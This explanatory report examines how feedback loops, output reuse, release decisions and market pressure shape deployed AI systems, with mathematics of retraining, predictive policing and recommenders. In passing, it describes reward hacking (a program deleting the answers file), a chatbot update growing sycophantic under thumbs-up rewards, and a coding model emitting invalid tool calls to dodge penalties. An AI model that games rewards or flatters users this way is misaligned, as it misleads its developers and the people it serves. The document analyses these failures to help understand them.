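# Unintended optimisation pressures in deployed AI systems

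## What shapes a deployed AI system besides its training objective?

To train a modern AI system, developers choose a number, called a loss or reward, that measures how well the system is doing, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system to improve it. The loss or reward used in the main training procedure is the system's designed objective. Other processes also affect what the system does. Users react to its answers, and developers may train on those reactions. Its text ends up on the web and later in the training data of other systems. Companies release some versions and shelve others, and rivals copy whatever sells. Each of these processes can make certain behaviours more common, even though nobody wrote those behaviours into the objective.

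### How developers train and release a model

Most current systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Training changes the weights, which are the strengths of these connections, to lower a loss or raise a reward. A loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and a reward measures how good they are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages.

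In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict the next piece of each text, and the loss is its prediction error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer a question.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so later models can acquire the tendencies of earlier ones.

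In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right. OpenAI combines many such signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them. The designed objective of a commercial chatbot is therefore a weighted combination of signals, and the model's behaviour depends partly on how much each signal counts.

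Deployment makes an AI system available for use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. After release, developers gather feedback and fine-tune the models again without repeating pretraining. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year.

### What counts as a secondary pressure

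A secondary pressure is any process, other than training on the designed objective, that makes some behaviours more common because of their effects. For this to happen, the behaviour must vary between answers or between versions of a model, some variants must survive or spread more than others, and this difference must depend on what the behaviour does, not on luck.

Suppose an assistant opens some of its answers with a compliment. Users give those answers slightly more thumbs-up ratings, and the developer adds well-rated answers to the next round of fine-tuning. The next version compliments people a little more often. This meets all three conditions, even though the developer never asked for compliments. Biologists use very similar conditions for natural selection, where inheritance from parent to offspring links the generations, as copied weights, reused text or stored notes do in AI systems.

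The definition does not depend on intention. A company may set up a loop deliberately, knowing exactly what it wants from it, and the loop may still favour something else.

A deployed system can influence its own future through a feedback loop, in which its outputs change the inputs, data or decisions that later shape it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), drew an early distinction between direct and hidden feedback loops. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as when an advertising model learns only from clicks on the adverts it chose to show. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving either one changes where people click, and so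 changes how the other behaves. This can also happen between systems with different owners, such as the stock-market models of two investment firms.

Sculley and colleagues used the term "analysis debt" for the resulting difficulty of predicting, before a model's release, how it will behave. They warned that feedback loops are harder to spot when they act gradually, as can happen when developers update a model infrequently.

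A feedback loop can change a system's inputs without selecting for any particular behaviour. The loops in the table can all meet the three conditions, though some meet them more clearly than others. Their lengths are approximate and vary widely between companies.

| Loop | What varies | What survives | Who decides | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates from live user feedback | Answers to real requests | Tendencies behind well-received answers, through new weights | Users by their reactions; developers by how they score them | Hours to months |
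| Context and memory | Things said in a conversation or saved as notes | Text that the system reads again later | The user, the memory software and the model's own outputs | Seconds to weeks |
| Reuse of outputs as data | Generated text, images and code | Outputs that enter a later training set | People who pick and publish; developers who filter | Weeks to years |
| Release decisions | Candidate models and training settings | The version that launches and the recipe behind it | Company staff, guided by tests and user trials | Days to months |
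| Users' adaptation | People's habits, tastes and working methods | Habits that fit the system | Users and institutions, mostly without a plan | Weeks to years |
| Market competition | Products and ways of building them | Those that win customers, money or prestige | Customers, investors and rival developers | Months to years |

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has the fastest update loop here with a published timetable. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version, which replaces the old one if it shows no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. Each round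 therefore filters the model's behaviour through users' reactions and the company's tests, but a behaviour that neither detects can still reach the released version.

Developers also exert selection pressure on a system when they decide which version to release. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a design for a forecasting AI and bars its developers from choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of a model) by the size of their errors after deployment. A forecast that people act on can help bring about the outcome it predicts, so a developer who always keeps the version whose forecasts came true favours versions that influence events as well as versions that predict them. The proposal therefore allows selection only on a fixed set of data.

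Users' adaptation shapes a system indirectly, because people change before the model does. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) gives the example of automated hiring screens. Candidates adjust their résumés, recruiters recalibrate their criteria and personnel departments revise their procedures, so the software soon receives applications that its own use has altered. These changes reach the model when developers next train on what people do. Filtering out machine-written text does not prevent this because, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out, models may already have influenced a person's behaviour before anyone records it as "human" data.

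*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines users' adaptation and the reuse of outputs in one mathematical model. Users pick the outputs they prefer, the developer retrains on those picks, and users' tastes then move part of the way towards what the new model typically produces. With no outside data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage, both in the model and in people's tastes, eventually crowds out all the others. If every round includes a large enough share of fixed reference data, the result no longer depends on the starting point. The paper assumes that tastes move this way and does not show it, but it cites experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions.

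Market competition shapes AI systems less directly. According to *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), models that score well on public benchmarks get promoted, and developers then build their next systems to score higher still. The paper calls this pressure "functionally identical" to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which slightly overstates the similarity. Benchmark rankings influence which training methods people reuse and which projects get money, a slower and noisier process than changing a model's weights directly. Competition can also favour speed, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the pace of development can push companies to prioritise speed over risk management. These pressures can shape systems even if no single company wants the result. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses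 the term "accidental steering" for cases where several parties, each optimising for its own goal, jointly alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate.

### Reward hacking, learned optimisers and drift

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. Manheim quotes a definition by the researcher Victoria Krakovna: the solution "literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem". One program returned an empty list, which counts as a sorted list. Another deleted the file that held the correct answers. In these cases the pressure comes from the designed objective and would exist even if nobody used the system. A secondary pressure is an additional one from another source. The two overlap in practice, because once a company turns users' reactions into a reward, a model can learn to hack that reward as well.

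A different worry is that the model itself may become an optimiser. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a model that searches through possible plans for those that score well on some internal objective. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer, and the training algorithm that produced it the base optimizer. They contrasted optimisers with bottle caps, which people have optimised to keep water in but which run no search themselves. Whether something is an optimiser, in their sense, depends on its internal structure and not on its behaviour. Secondary pressures don't require this structure, so a chatbot can become more flattering from one version to the next without having any goal.

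Whatever selects a model's behaviour also selects the internal computation that produces it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that a pattern of computation gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads to the pattern being selected. They add that reward may not explain all of this selection. Developers also revise their models after looking at held-out evaluations, which are tests whose results they do not use for training, and a pattern that does well on these tests gains an advantage that did not come from reward.

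Drift is change without selection. Suppose a developer retrains a model on a random sample of its own outputs. If the sample happens to omit a rare phrase, the next model will use that phrase less or not at all, even though the phrase's effects played no part in its omission. If the developer repeated the whole process, a different phrase would probably disappear. Selection tends to change the model in the same direction each time, at least from the same starting point, so repeating the process is the natural way to tell drift from selection.

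Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, show mathematically how curation affects a model that retrains on a mixture of real data and its own outputs. If nobody curates the outputs, a model that can fit the real data well enough and starts close to the best fit will return to it. If people pick the outputs they like, even a model that matches the real data perfectly will move away from that data, towards whatever people pick.

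### When a filter works as a reward

That last result makes the border between objective and secondary pressure hard to draw. In the curated version, the model sees several candidates' worth of its own work reduced to one pick, and it trains by plain imitation of the picks. It never receives a score. Let *r* stand for how much people like an output. When they choose from a very large number of candidates, Ferbach and colleagues find that each round changes the share of that output as follows:

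new share = old share × *e*^*r* ÷ (average of *e*^*r* over all current outputs)

Each round of picking and copying outputs makes the better-liked ones more common relative to the rest. After *t* rounds, an output's original probability is weighted by *e*^(*t* × *r*), where *r* measures how strongly the selection favours it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, has a solution of the same form, with a penalty weight of 1/*t*. More rounds therefore have the same effect as a smaller penalty. A developer who thinks of this as collecting good examples is, in effect, running reinforcement learning on an unwritten reward.

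The same logic applies to a simple rule for discarding data. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered examples maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing bad examples as a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning, in which examples with a positive reward are weighted in proportion to that reward and all others have zero weight.

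A discarded training example has no direct effect on the model, but discarding it can still make the behaviour it contains more or less likely. If the model learns to imitate every remaining example, the discarded behaviour becomes less likely. If remaining examples can also be penalised, outputs that get discarded escape the penalty, so a rule meant only to clean up the data can favour the outputs it removes. Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls (broken commands to other software) when training Composer, which learned to produce them on tasks it would probably fail. The developers wrote both the reward and the discard rule, but only the reward was part of the designed objective, so the rule was a secondary pressure.

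### Three senses of "matters more"

The claim that an unintended optimisation pressure matters more than the training objective can mean different things, and each meaning has its own test. All the tests start from the question of what would change if someone removed the feedback loop behind the pressure but kept the objective.

In the weakest sense, the loop explains more of the later change in behaviour. Suppose that over a year of updates, flattery rises from 10% to 16% of a chatbot's answers, but only from 10% to 11% in an otherwise identical chatbot trained without user ratings. The loop then accounts for five of the six percentage points, even though the original training produced nearly everything else the chatbot can do, including writing sentences.

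A feedback loop can also determine behaviour that the designed objective leaves open. Different behaviours may earn the same score, as when a correct answer is warm or dry, long or short. If removing the loop changes the behaviour but not the score, the loop was determining which of several equally scored behaviours appeared. Even weak pressure from the loop might be enough to do this.

The strongest claim is that the feedback loop overrides the training objective. To support it, a test should show the behaviour moving one way when the loop is cut and the opposite way when it runs, with measurably worse results on the designed objective when it runs. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which became noticeably more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), comes close to describing such a case. The company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down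 ratings, along with other changes, and it believed that together they had made its main reward count for less, although that reward had until then kept the model from flattering people too much. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no comparison that removed only the ratings-based reward, so the incident is consistent with the strongest claim but doesn't establish it.

How hard the test is depends on the loop. For context and memory it is very easy, since anyone can open a fresh conversation with memory switched off. For live feedback, a company can train a second version without the ratings if it is willing to pay for it. Sculley and colleagues suggested partly cutting direct loops by adding some randomness to what a system shows people or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. But nobody can rerun a market or find a large population that chatbots have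 not influenced, so for those loops the comparison has to come from models and simulations, or from natural experiments when available.

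## How can a weak or slow feedback loop decide the outcome?

When each round of a feedback loop starts from the result of the last, a small push that keeps the same direction can eventually move the system a long way. Whether it does depends mostly on how much of each change carries over to the next round and on whether the designed objective counteracts the push. Two bodies of mathematics that help to work this out are the theory of models that developers retrain on data the models have influenced and the theory of natural selection.

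### Retraining on data that the model has changed

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when an app forecasts that a road will be clear and drivers crowd onto it.

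The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, retell the answer that three other economists gave in the 1950s. Suppose that the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, the outcomes then form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. This line must meet the diagonal where the two numbers are equal, so at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

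Machine learning developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect data that its use has affected, fit the next model to those data and repeat. A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged. It has the lowest loss on the data it helps to produce, but another model might produce different data and have a lower loss on those. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it helps to produce.

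Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins, some favouring heads and others tails. The favoured side comes up with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias, θ is the bias the model predicts, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the flip. Each retraining replaces θ with the bias in the latest data, μ + εθ, so θ converges to μ/(1 − ε), whereas the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124, approaching 0.125, while the optimum is about 0.167.

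At the stable point, the model predicts the favoured side with 62.5% confidence, and that side comes up 62.5% of the time. At the optimum, it predicts 66.7%, but the true figure is 63.3%. The average squared error is slightly lower at the optimum (0.2333 against 0.2344) because the exaggerated prediction makes the flips more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for reducing the loss by fitting the outcomes better, and "steering" for reducing it by making the outcomes easier to predict.

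They also compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the model. Stability is therefore poor evidence that a model is good, and so is accuracy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always attainable, however they influence the data, and shows that they are often undesirable.

Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if

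ε < γ ÷ L

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and L measures how strongly the training update responds to a change in the data. The model's influence on the data must be weak compared with the curvature of the loss. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. If it is 0.9, they may remove only 65%.

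Many real systems break this condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses public schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Near the cutoff, a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a student gets help, which makes the student's actual chance of graduating jump. In an extreme case, where the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, there is no stable point, and retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when a stable point exists, strong feedback can make it extremely hard to compute.

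Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the developer choose at random among successive models. With a suitable training algorithm, this mixture is stable regardless of how the models influence the data. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number of deployments this takes, which matters because a large social media platform may manage only a few dozen a year. They call the older assumption of weak influence necessary in theory but "patently false in practice". Their method also has a practical limit, because the number of deployments it needs grows with the number of parameters, and a large language model has billions.

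### When feedback is stronger for some items than others

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses retraining when the model's influence is strong. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time of a video in round t is then

αf∗ + βf(t)

The term f(t) is the model's current prediction. The stable signal, f∗, is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and α is the strength of that signal. The feedback strength, β, is how much of the current prediction reappears in the next round's data.

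The next model minimises its squared error plus a penalty on large predictions. If a video's average watch time is m, its new prediction, a, minimises (a − m)² + δa², where the developer chooses the size of the penalty, δ. Setting the derivative, 2(a − m) + 2δa, to zero gives a = m/(1 + δ). Putting the expression for watch time in place of m gives the update rule:

f(t+1) = (αf∗ + βf(t)) ÷ (1 + δ)

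At a stable point, f(t+1) and f(t) are the same number, f. Then (1 + δ)f = αf∗ + βf, and so

f = αf∗ ÷ (1 + δ − β)

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting point if |β| < 1 + δ. The developer can ensure this by raising δ.

If β is the same for every video, a strong loop need not override a weak quality signal that is present in every round. The formula multiplies every video's signal by the same factor, so the final ranking follows quality, even if quality has much less influence than the model. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on the quality of the item. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, the stable prediction is 0.1f∗/(1 − 0.9), which equals f∗. An initial error shrinks by 10% per round and falls to a tenth of its size after 22 rounds. Even with a β of 5,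 the predictions have the right order if δ is 10, though they have the wrong size. Hardt extends the argument to language models that train partly on their own text.

The ranking can go wrong when the feedback strength, β, differs between items. Suppose two videos have the same model-independent part, αf∗ = 0.2. People usually search for video A by name, so its feedback strength is 0.5. Video B depends on where the platform places it, so its feedback strength is 0.9. There is no penalty, and both predictions start at zero.

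| Round | Video A (β = 0.5) | Video B (β = 0.9) | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 1.76 | 4.4 |
| Stable point | 0.40 | 2.00 | 5.0 |

Feedback alone has created a fivefold gap between two equally good videos. At the stable point both predictions are accurate, because people watch video B five times as much, so a developer who checked the model against new data would find nothing wrong with it.

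Hardt acknowledges that uneven feedback rescales each item separately, so the result need not follow the stable signal. Uneven feedback can even reverse the order. If video A were better, with a stable part of 0.3, it would settle at 0.6, still far below video B. A penalty of δ = 1 would correct the order, making the predictions 0.20 for video A and 0.18 for video B. But the penalty has to exceed 0.7, and a developer can't work out that threshold without knowing both feedback strengths, which can be estimated from successive models. If the videos are equally good, no finite penalty completely removes the gap between their predictions, which are 0.13 and 0.18 at δ = 1.

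Another remedy is to rescale the set of predictions to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the right direction under uniform positive feedback of any strength, except when the model starts exactly opposite to the signal. An extended version allows some unevenness but still assumes that feedback acting on the stable signal leaves the proportions between items unchanged, which is not true for the two videos.

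Weak feedback has little effect in this model. A β of 0.1 raises the stable prediction only 11% above the signal. The effect grows steeply as β approaches 1, and raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the stable prediction. When β is 1 and there is no penalty, video B has no stable point, and its prediction rises by 0.2 every round.

Retraining less often slows the loop but doesn't change the outcome, because the formula for the stable point doesn't include the length of a round. Video B needs 29 rounds to come within 5% of its final value, which takes about ten months at 36 deployments a year and just over seven years at one per quarter. A one-off correction doesn't last. If the developer resets video B's prediction to 0.4, it is back above 1.4 ten rounds later.

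### How small advantages compound

Selection can amplify a weak pressure, because a persistent advantage compounds until the trait has taken over. Biologists describe this with the replicator equation, which *Natural Selection in the Wake of Catastrophe* (2026) applies to antibiotic resistance. Ferbach and colleagues' formula for outputs that people pick and developers copy has the same form, except that shares change once a round instead of continuously.

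With only two variants, such as answers that contain a compliment and answers that do not, it is easier to follow the odds, meaning the share with the trait divided by the share without it. A constant advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every round. If the odds grow by 5% a round, then

odds after t rounds = starting odds × 1.05^t

If each round of feedback raises a trait's odds by 5%, a trait found in 1% of answers will appear in half of them after about 94 rounds. Its odds must grow 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 rounds.

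| Growth in odds per round | Rounds from 1% to 50% | Five-hour rounds | Monthly rounds | Quarterly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 96 days | 38 years | 115 years |
| 5% | 94 | 20 days | 8 years | 24 years |
| 20% | 25 | 5 days | 2 years | 6 years |

Cursor updates its coding model roughly every five hours. At that pace, a small advantage that would take about 25 years to spread through quarterly releases could spread in three weeks.

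It would also be easy to miss at the start. The first round raises the trait's share of answers from 1% to 1.05%, and after 47 rounds the share is still only about 9%. The next 47 rounds bring it to half, and 47 more to about 91%.

These figures assume that the advantage stays constant, which is much more plausible over 20 days than over 24 years. Companies replace their models and users' tastes change. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download), reports that human raters changed how much importance they gave to different qualities of an answer. A pressure that changes direction from one release to the next has little cumulative effect. For quarterly releases, an advantage of 5% matters little in practice, but one of 20% might matter.

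Constant growth in the odds also fits some training methods better than others. It follows from the rule of picking and copying outputs, but Reflection AI used a different equation for reinforcement learning:

change in log-odds ≈ 2κηg × π(1 − π)

The log-odds are the logarithm of π/(1 − π), where π is the share of answers with the trait. The trait's advantage, g, is how many standard deviations higher the rewards are for answers with the trait than for the alternatives. The product κη is a constant that sets the speed of learning. In the algorithm the company used, each answer changes the model in proportion to how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. A rare trait appears in few answers, so it produces few updates. The factor π(1 − π) is about 0.01 when 1% of answers have the trait and 0.25 when half of them do, so the log-odds grow about 25 times as fast at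 50% as at 1%.

That makes it risky to project growth from the rate at one moment. If the trait's odds grow by 5% a round when it is at 1%, growth then speeds up and the trait reaches 50% in a little over 20 rounds. If the odds are growing by 5% a round when the trait is at 50%, it must have taken about 550 rounds to get there from 1%.

The evidence for this approach is good, though it comes from one company. Reflection AI set the learning constant using a single training run and took its other measurements before reinforcement learning began. A version of the equation for the reward itself then predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on how well the model could do when given several attempts. The equation for behaviours correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. All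 of these tests used training rewards, so it is still unclear whether the same equation describes advantages that come from users or from release decisions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for such changes.

Selection also requires a behaviour to occur often enough to be rewarded. Before reinforcement learning, Beam rarely gave "I don't know" as an answer, so Reflection AI had to add examples of this behaviour to the fine-tuning data before rewards could strengthen it.

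Even a trait with an advantage may disappear by chance while it is rare. *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment* (2018), a mathematical study of a long-running experiment on bacteria, estimates that a single new variant's probability of taking over is roughly its advantage divided by half the variance in the number of offspring. With an advantage of 5% and a variance of 1, the probability is 10%, so nine in ten such variants disappear. This kind of luck matters when a company chooses among a handful of candidate models, but much less for a habit that appears in 1% of a million answers, because 10,000 copies are unlikely to all disappear by chance.

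### Where the designed objective leaves behaviour open

In the equation that Reflection AI used, a trait that doesn't affect the reward has a g of zero and stays at its initial share. Any other steady pressure, however weak, then determines whether the trait spreads. Suppose the designed objective changes a trait's log-odds by A in each round and a secondary pressure changes them by B. If the two simply add, the trait spreads whenever A + B is positive. A secondary pressure of 0.049, which is the 5% growth from before, takes the trait from 1% to 50% in 94 rounds if A is zero. If A is −0.1, the trait declines under the same secondary pressure. Whether a secondary pressure spreads a trait therefore depends on the opposing pressure as well as its own strength, and many traits face no opposing pressure.

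Other traits, such as the length or warmth of an answer, vary by degree. Let d be the distance between a trait's current level and the level with the lowest loss, and suppose the loss rises by kd²/2, where k is the curvature. If a loop pushes with a constant force h, the trait moves until the objective pushes back equally hard, at d = h/k. A force of 0.1 moves the trait by 0.01 if the curvature is 10, by 1 if it is 0.1, and without limit if it is zero.

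The convergence condition for retraining has the same feature. When the curvature γ is zero, no positive influence is small enough to satisfy it, and Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining fails to converge. A model has one parameter, θ, between −1 and 1. Deploying it produces data with the value εθ, and the loss is proportional to θ times that value. If the data are positive, the next model has its lowest loss at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes the data negative, so the model after it has its lowest loss at θ = 1. Unless θ starts at zero, the model swings from one end of its range to the other in every round, even if ε is 0.001.

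Real objectives are rarely flat everywhere. A chatbot's answers can become somewhat longer without becoming less correct, but at some length they start to confuse people or leave out what matters. A feedback loop that favours long answers can lengthen them across the flat part, and stops where the designed objective starts to penalise extra length. A test that measures only correctness will show no change as the answers lengthen.

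Developers can add resistance by penalising movement away from a reference point. Perdomo and colleagues suggest this for losses that lack curvature, because a quadratic penalty adds curvature. In the example above, a penalty of δd²/2 changes the final distance to h/(k + δ), which is finite even if k is zero.

How well a penalty works over many releases depends on its reference point. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, penalises a model for straying from the model it started from. If a trait earns 0.05 more reward than its absence and the penalty weight is also 0.05, training multiplies the trait's odds by *e*, or about 2.7. When the developer trains every release against the same original model, the trait goes from 1% to 2.7% and stays there. When each release instead takes the previous one as its reference, the same penalty limits only the change per release, so the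 odds grow 2.7-fold every time and the trait reaches 60% at the fifth release.

A developer can also penalise one trait directly. Reflection AI trained Beam on some tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing information, and the model started asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The company added two automatic graders that penalised responses for needless content and for withholding answers, and the questions became less common. Such a penalty works only on traits that someone has noticed, while a general penalty also covers unnoticed traits but holds back improvements as well.

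## What have feedback loops done in recommender systems and predictive policing?

Years before chatbots became popular, crime-prediction software and recommender systems were already learning from data they had influenced, so they offer a longer record for checking the theory. The evidence on policing comes mainly from a mathematical model and simulations. For recommenders, researchers have also run randomised experiments on thousands of real users.

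### Patrols and the crimes they record

A predictive policing system uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Residents report some crimes, and officers discover others. Officers can discover crimes only in places they visit, so the system's predictions influence the records it uses to make later predictions.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this loop as an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

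1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the area that matches its colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of that colour.

An area with more balls gets more visits, and so more chances to gain balls. Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball for each area. Neither area has an advantage, so A's share of the patrols drifts before it settles. It is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on early luck. If the urn starts with ten balls for each area, A's share usually settles between 30% and 70%.

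If the crime rates differ, the loop also favours the area with the higher rate. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend about 52% of their time in B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that under the loop B's share tends towards 100%.

That proof describes the very distant future. The loop slows down as the urn fills, because each new ball matters less. If the two areas start with equal records and chance plays no part, A's records must grow to about 3.5 billion times their starting number before B gets 90% of the patrols. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more or when old records expire. Old records do expire in PredPol, the best-known commercial system, which trains only on a limited window of past data.

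Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols for drug crime in Oakland, California, using the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379). Estimates from public health data put their daily drug-use incidents at 3.69 and 2.82, so patrols in proportion to those estimates would go to the first neighbourhood 57% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, with each record having a 1% chance of expiring each day, the urn model moved towards sending every patrol to the first neighbourhood. Residents' reports reduce the error because they don't depend on where officers go. If residents' reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first neighbourhood 60% of the patrols.

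The proposed correction discards some records of the crimes that officers discover. The chance of discarding a record equals its area's share of patrols. Suppose A gets 90% of the patrols and officers discover a crime on 10% of visits to either area. In 1,000 days they record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's, which leaves nine from each. It works on the system's inputs, so a police force could apply it without altering the software. In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol, the split of patrols fluctuated wildly without the correction and stayed around the right value with it.

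Only the recorded incidents and the drug-use estimates are real data. The feedback loop is simulated, and the simulation assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Real records can be much less accurate. A third Oakland neighbourhood had 7 recorded incidents and the first had about 87 times as many, although estimated drug use was only about a third lower in the third neighbourhood. This gap shows how poorly police records can measure crime, but it isn't evidence that prediction software made the records less accurate.

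In the simulation, the loop defeats the system's purpose because patrols no longer match where crime occurs. It does not clearly defeat the designed objective, which is to predict recorded incidents, because an area that gets all the patrols will supply nearly all the discoveries. Similarly, in the earlier example, heavily promoting the video made the high prediction for it come true.

### How a recommender can change its own data

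A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show people, usually by predicting what they will click, watch or share. Suppose angry posts get a larger share of clicks this year than last. The recommender may have learned what its users already liked. Users who dislike angry posts may have left, so the remaining users' clicks make up more of the total. Or the posts may have changed what people want. Click data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

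Early theoretical work concentrated on how users' tastes change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which a click raises the user's interest in an item by a small step, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. Someone with an interest score of 0.5 clicks 62% of the time, so their interest rises on average, which makes the next click more likely. Someone with a score below zero usually ignores the item and loses interest. The paper calls the process degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from its starting point, and proves that under fairly mild conditions this happens with any item the system keeps showing forever.

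The recommender then affects only how fast users' interests change. In simulations with five items on display at a time, interests changed most slowly when recommendations were random, and fastest when the recommender had information about which items would strengthen interest most quickly. Trying items at random can slow the change, but it can also help the system find the items that strengthen users' interest most. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues favour continually adding new items and limiting how often each one appears. Their simulated users never get bored, though, and the paper does not test that assumption on people.

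Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether developers could predict such changes before releasing a recommender. A system that maximises long-term engagement can benefit from moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. But people's tastes also change for other reasons, so measuring the system's influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues used two: the tastes a user started with, and the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Their proposed objective is

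engagement + ν₁ × (value by initial tastes) + ν₂ × (value by tastes under random recommendations)

The developer chooses the weights ν₁ and ν₂. An item scores lower overall if it appeals to the user only because the recommender has changed their preferences. The table gives the results for simulated users, with all three terms weighted equally in the penalised version.

| What the score measures | Recommender that looks one step ahead | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with penalty |
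|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but with items that had no value by the users' original tastes. With the penalty, it recommended items that did have value by those tastes, but got about 30% less engagement. Results were similar when the recommender trained on a model of users fitted to their past choices, as a real company's would have to. However, Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some tastes produce more engagement than others, so the experiment shows that the penalty can work but doesn't show that real recommenders manipulate people. The penalty also discourages changes of taste that users would welcome.

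### Experiments on real feeds

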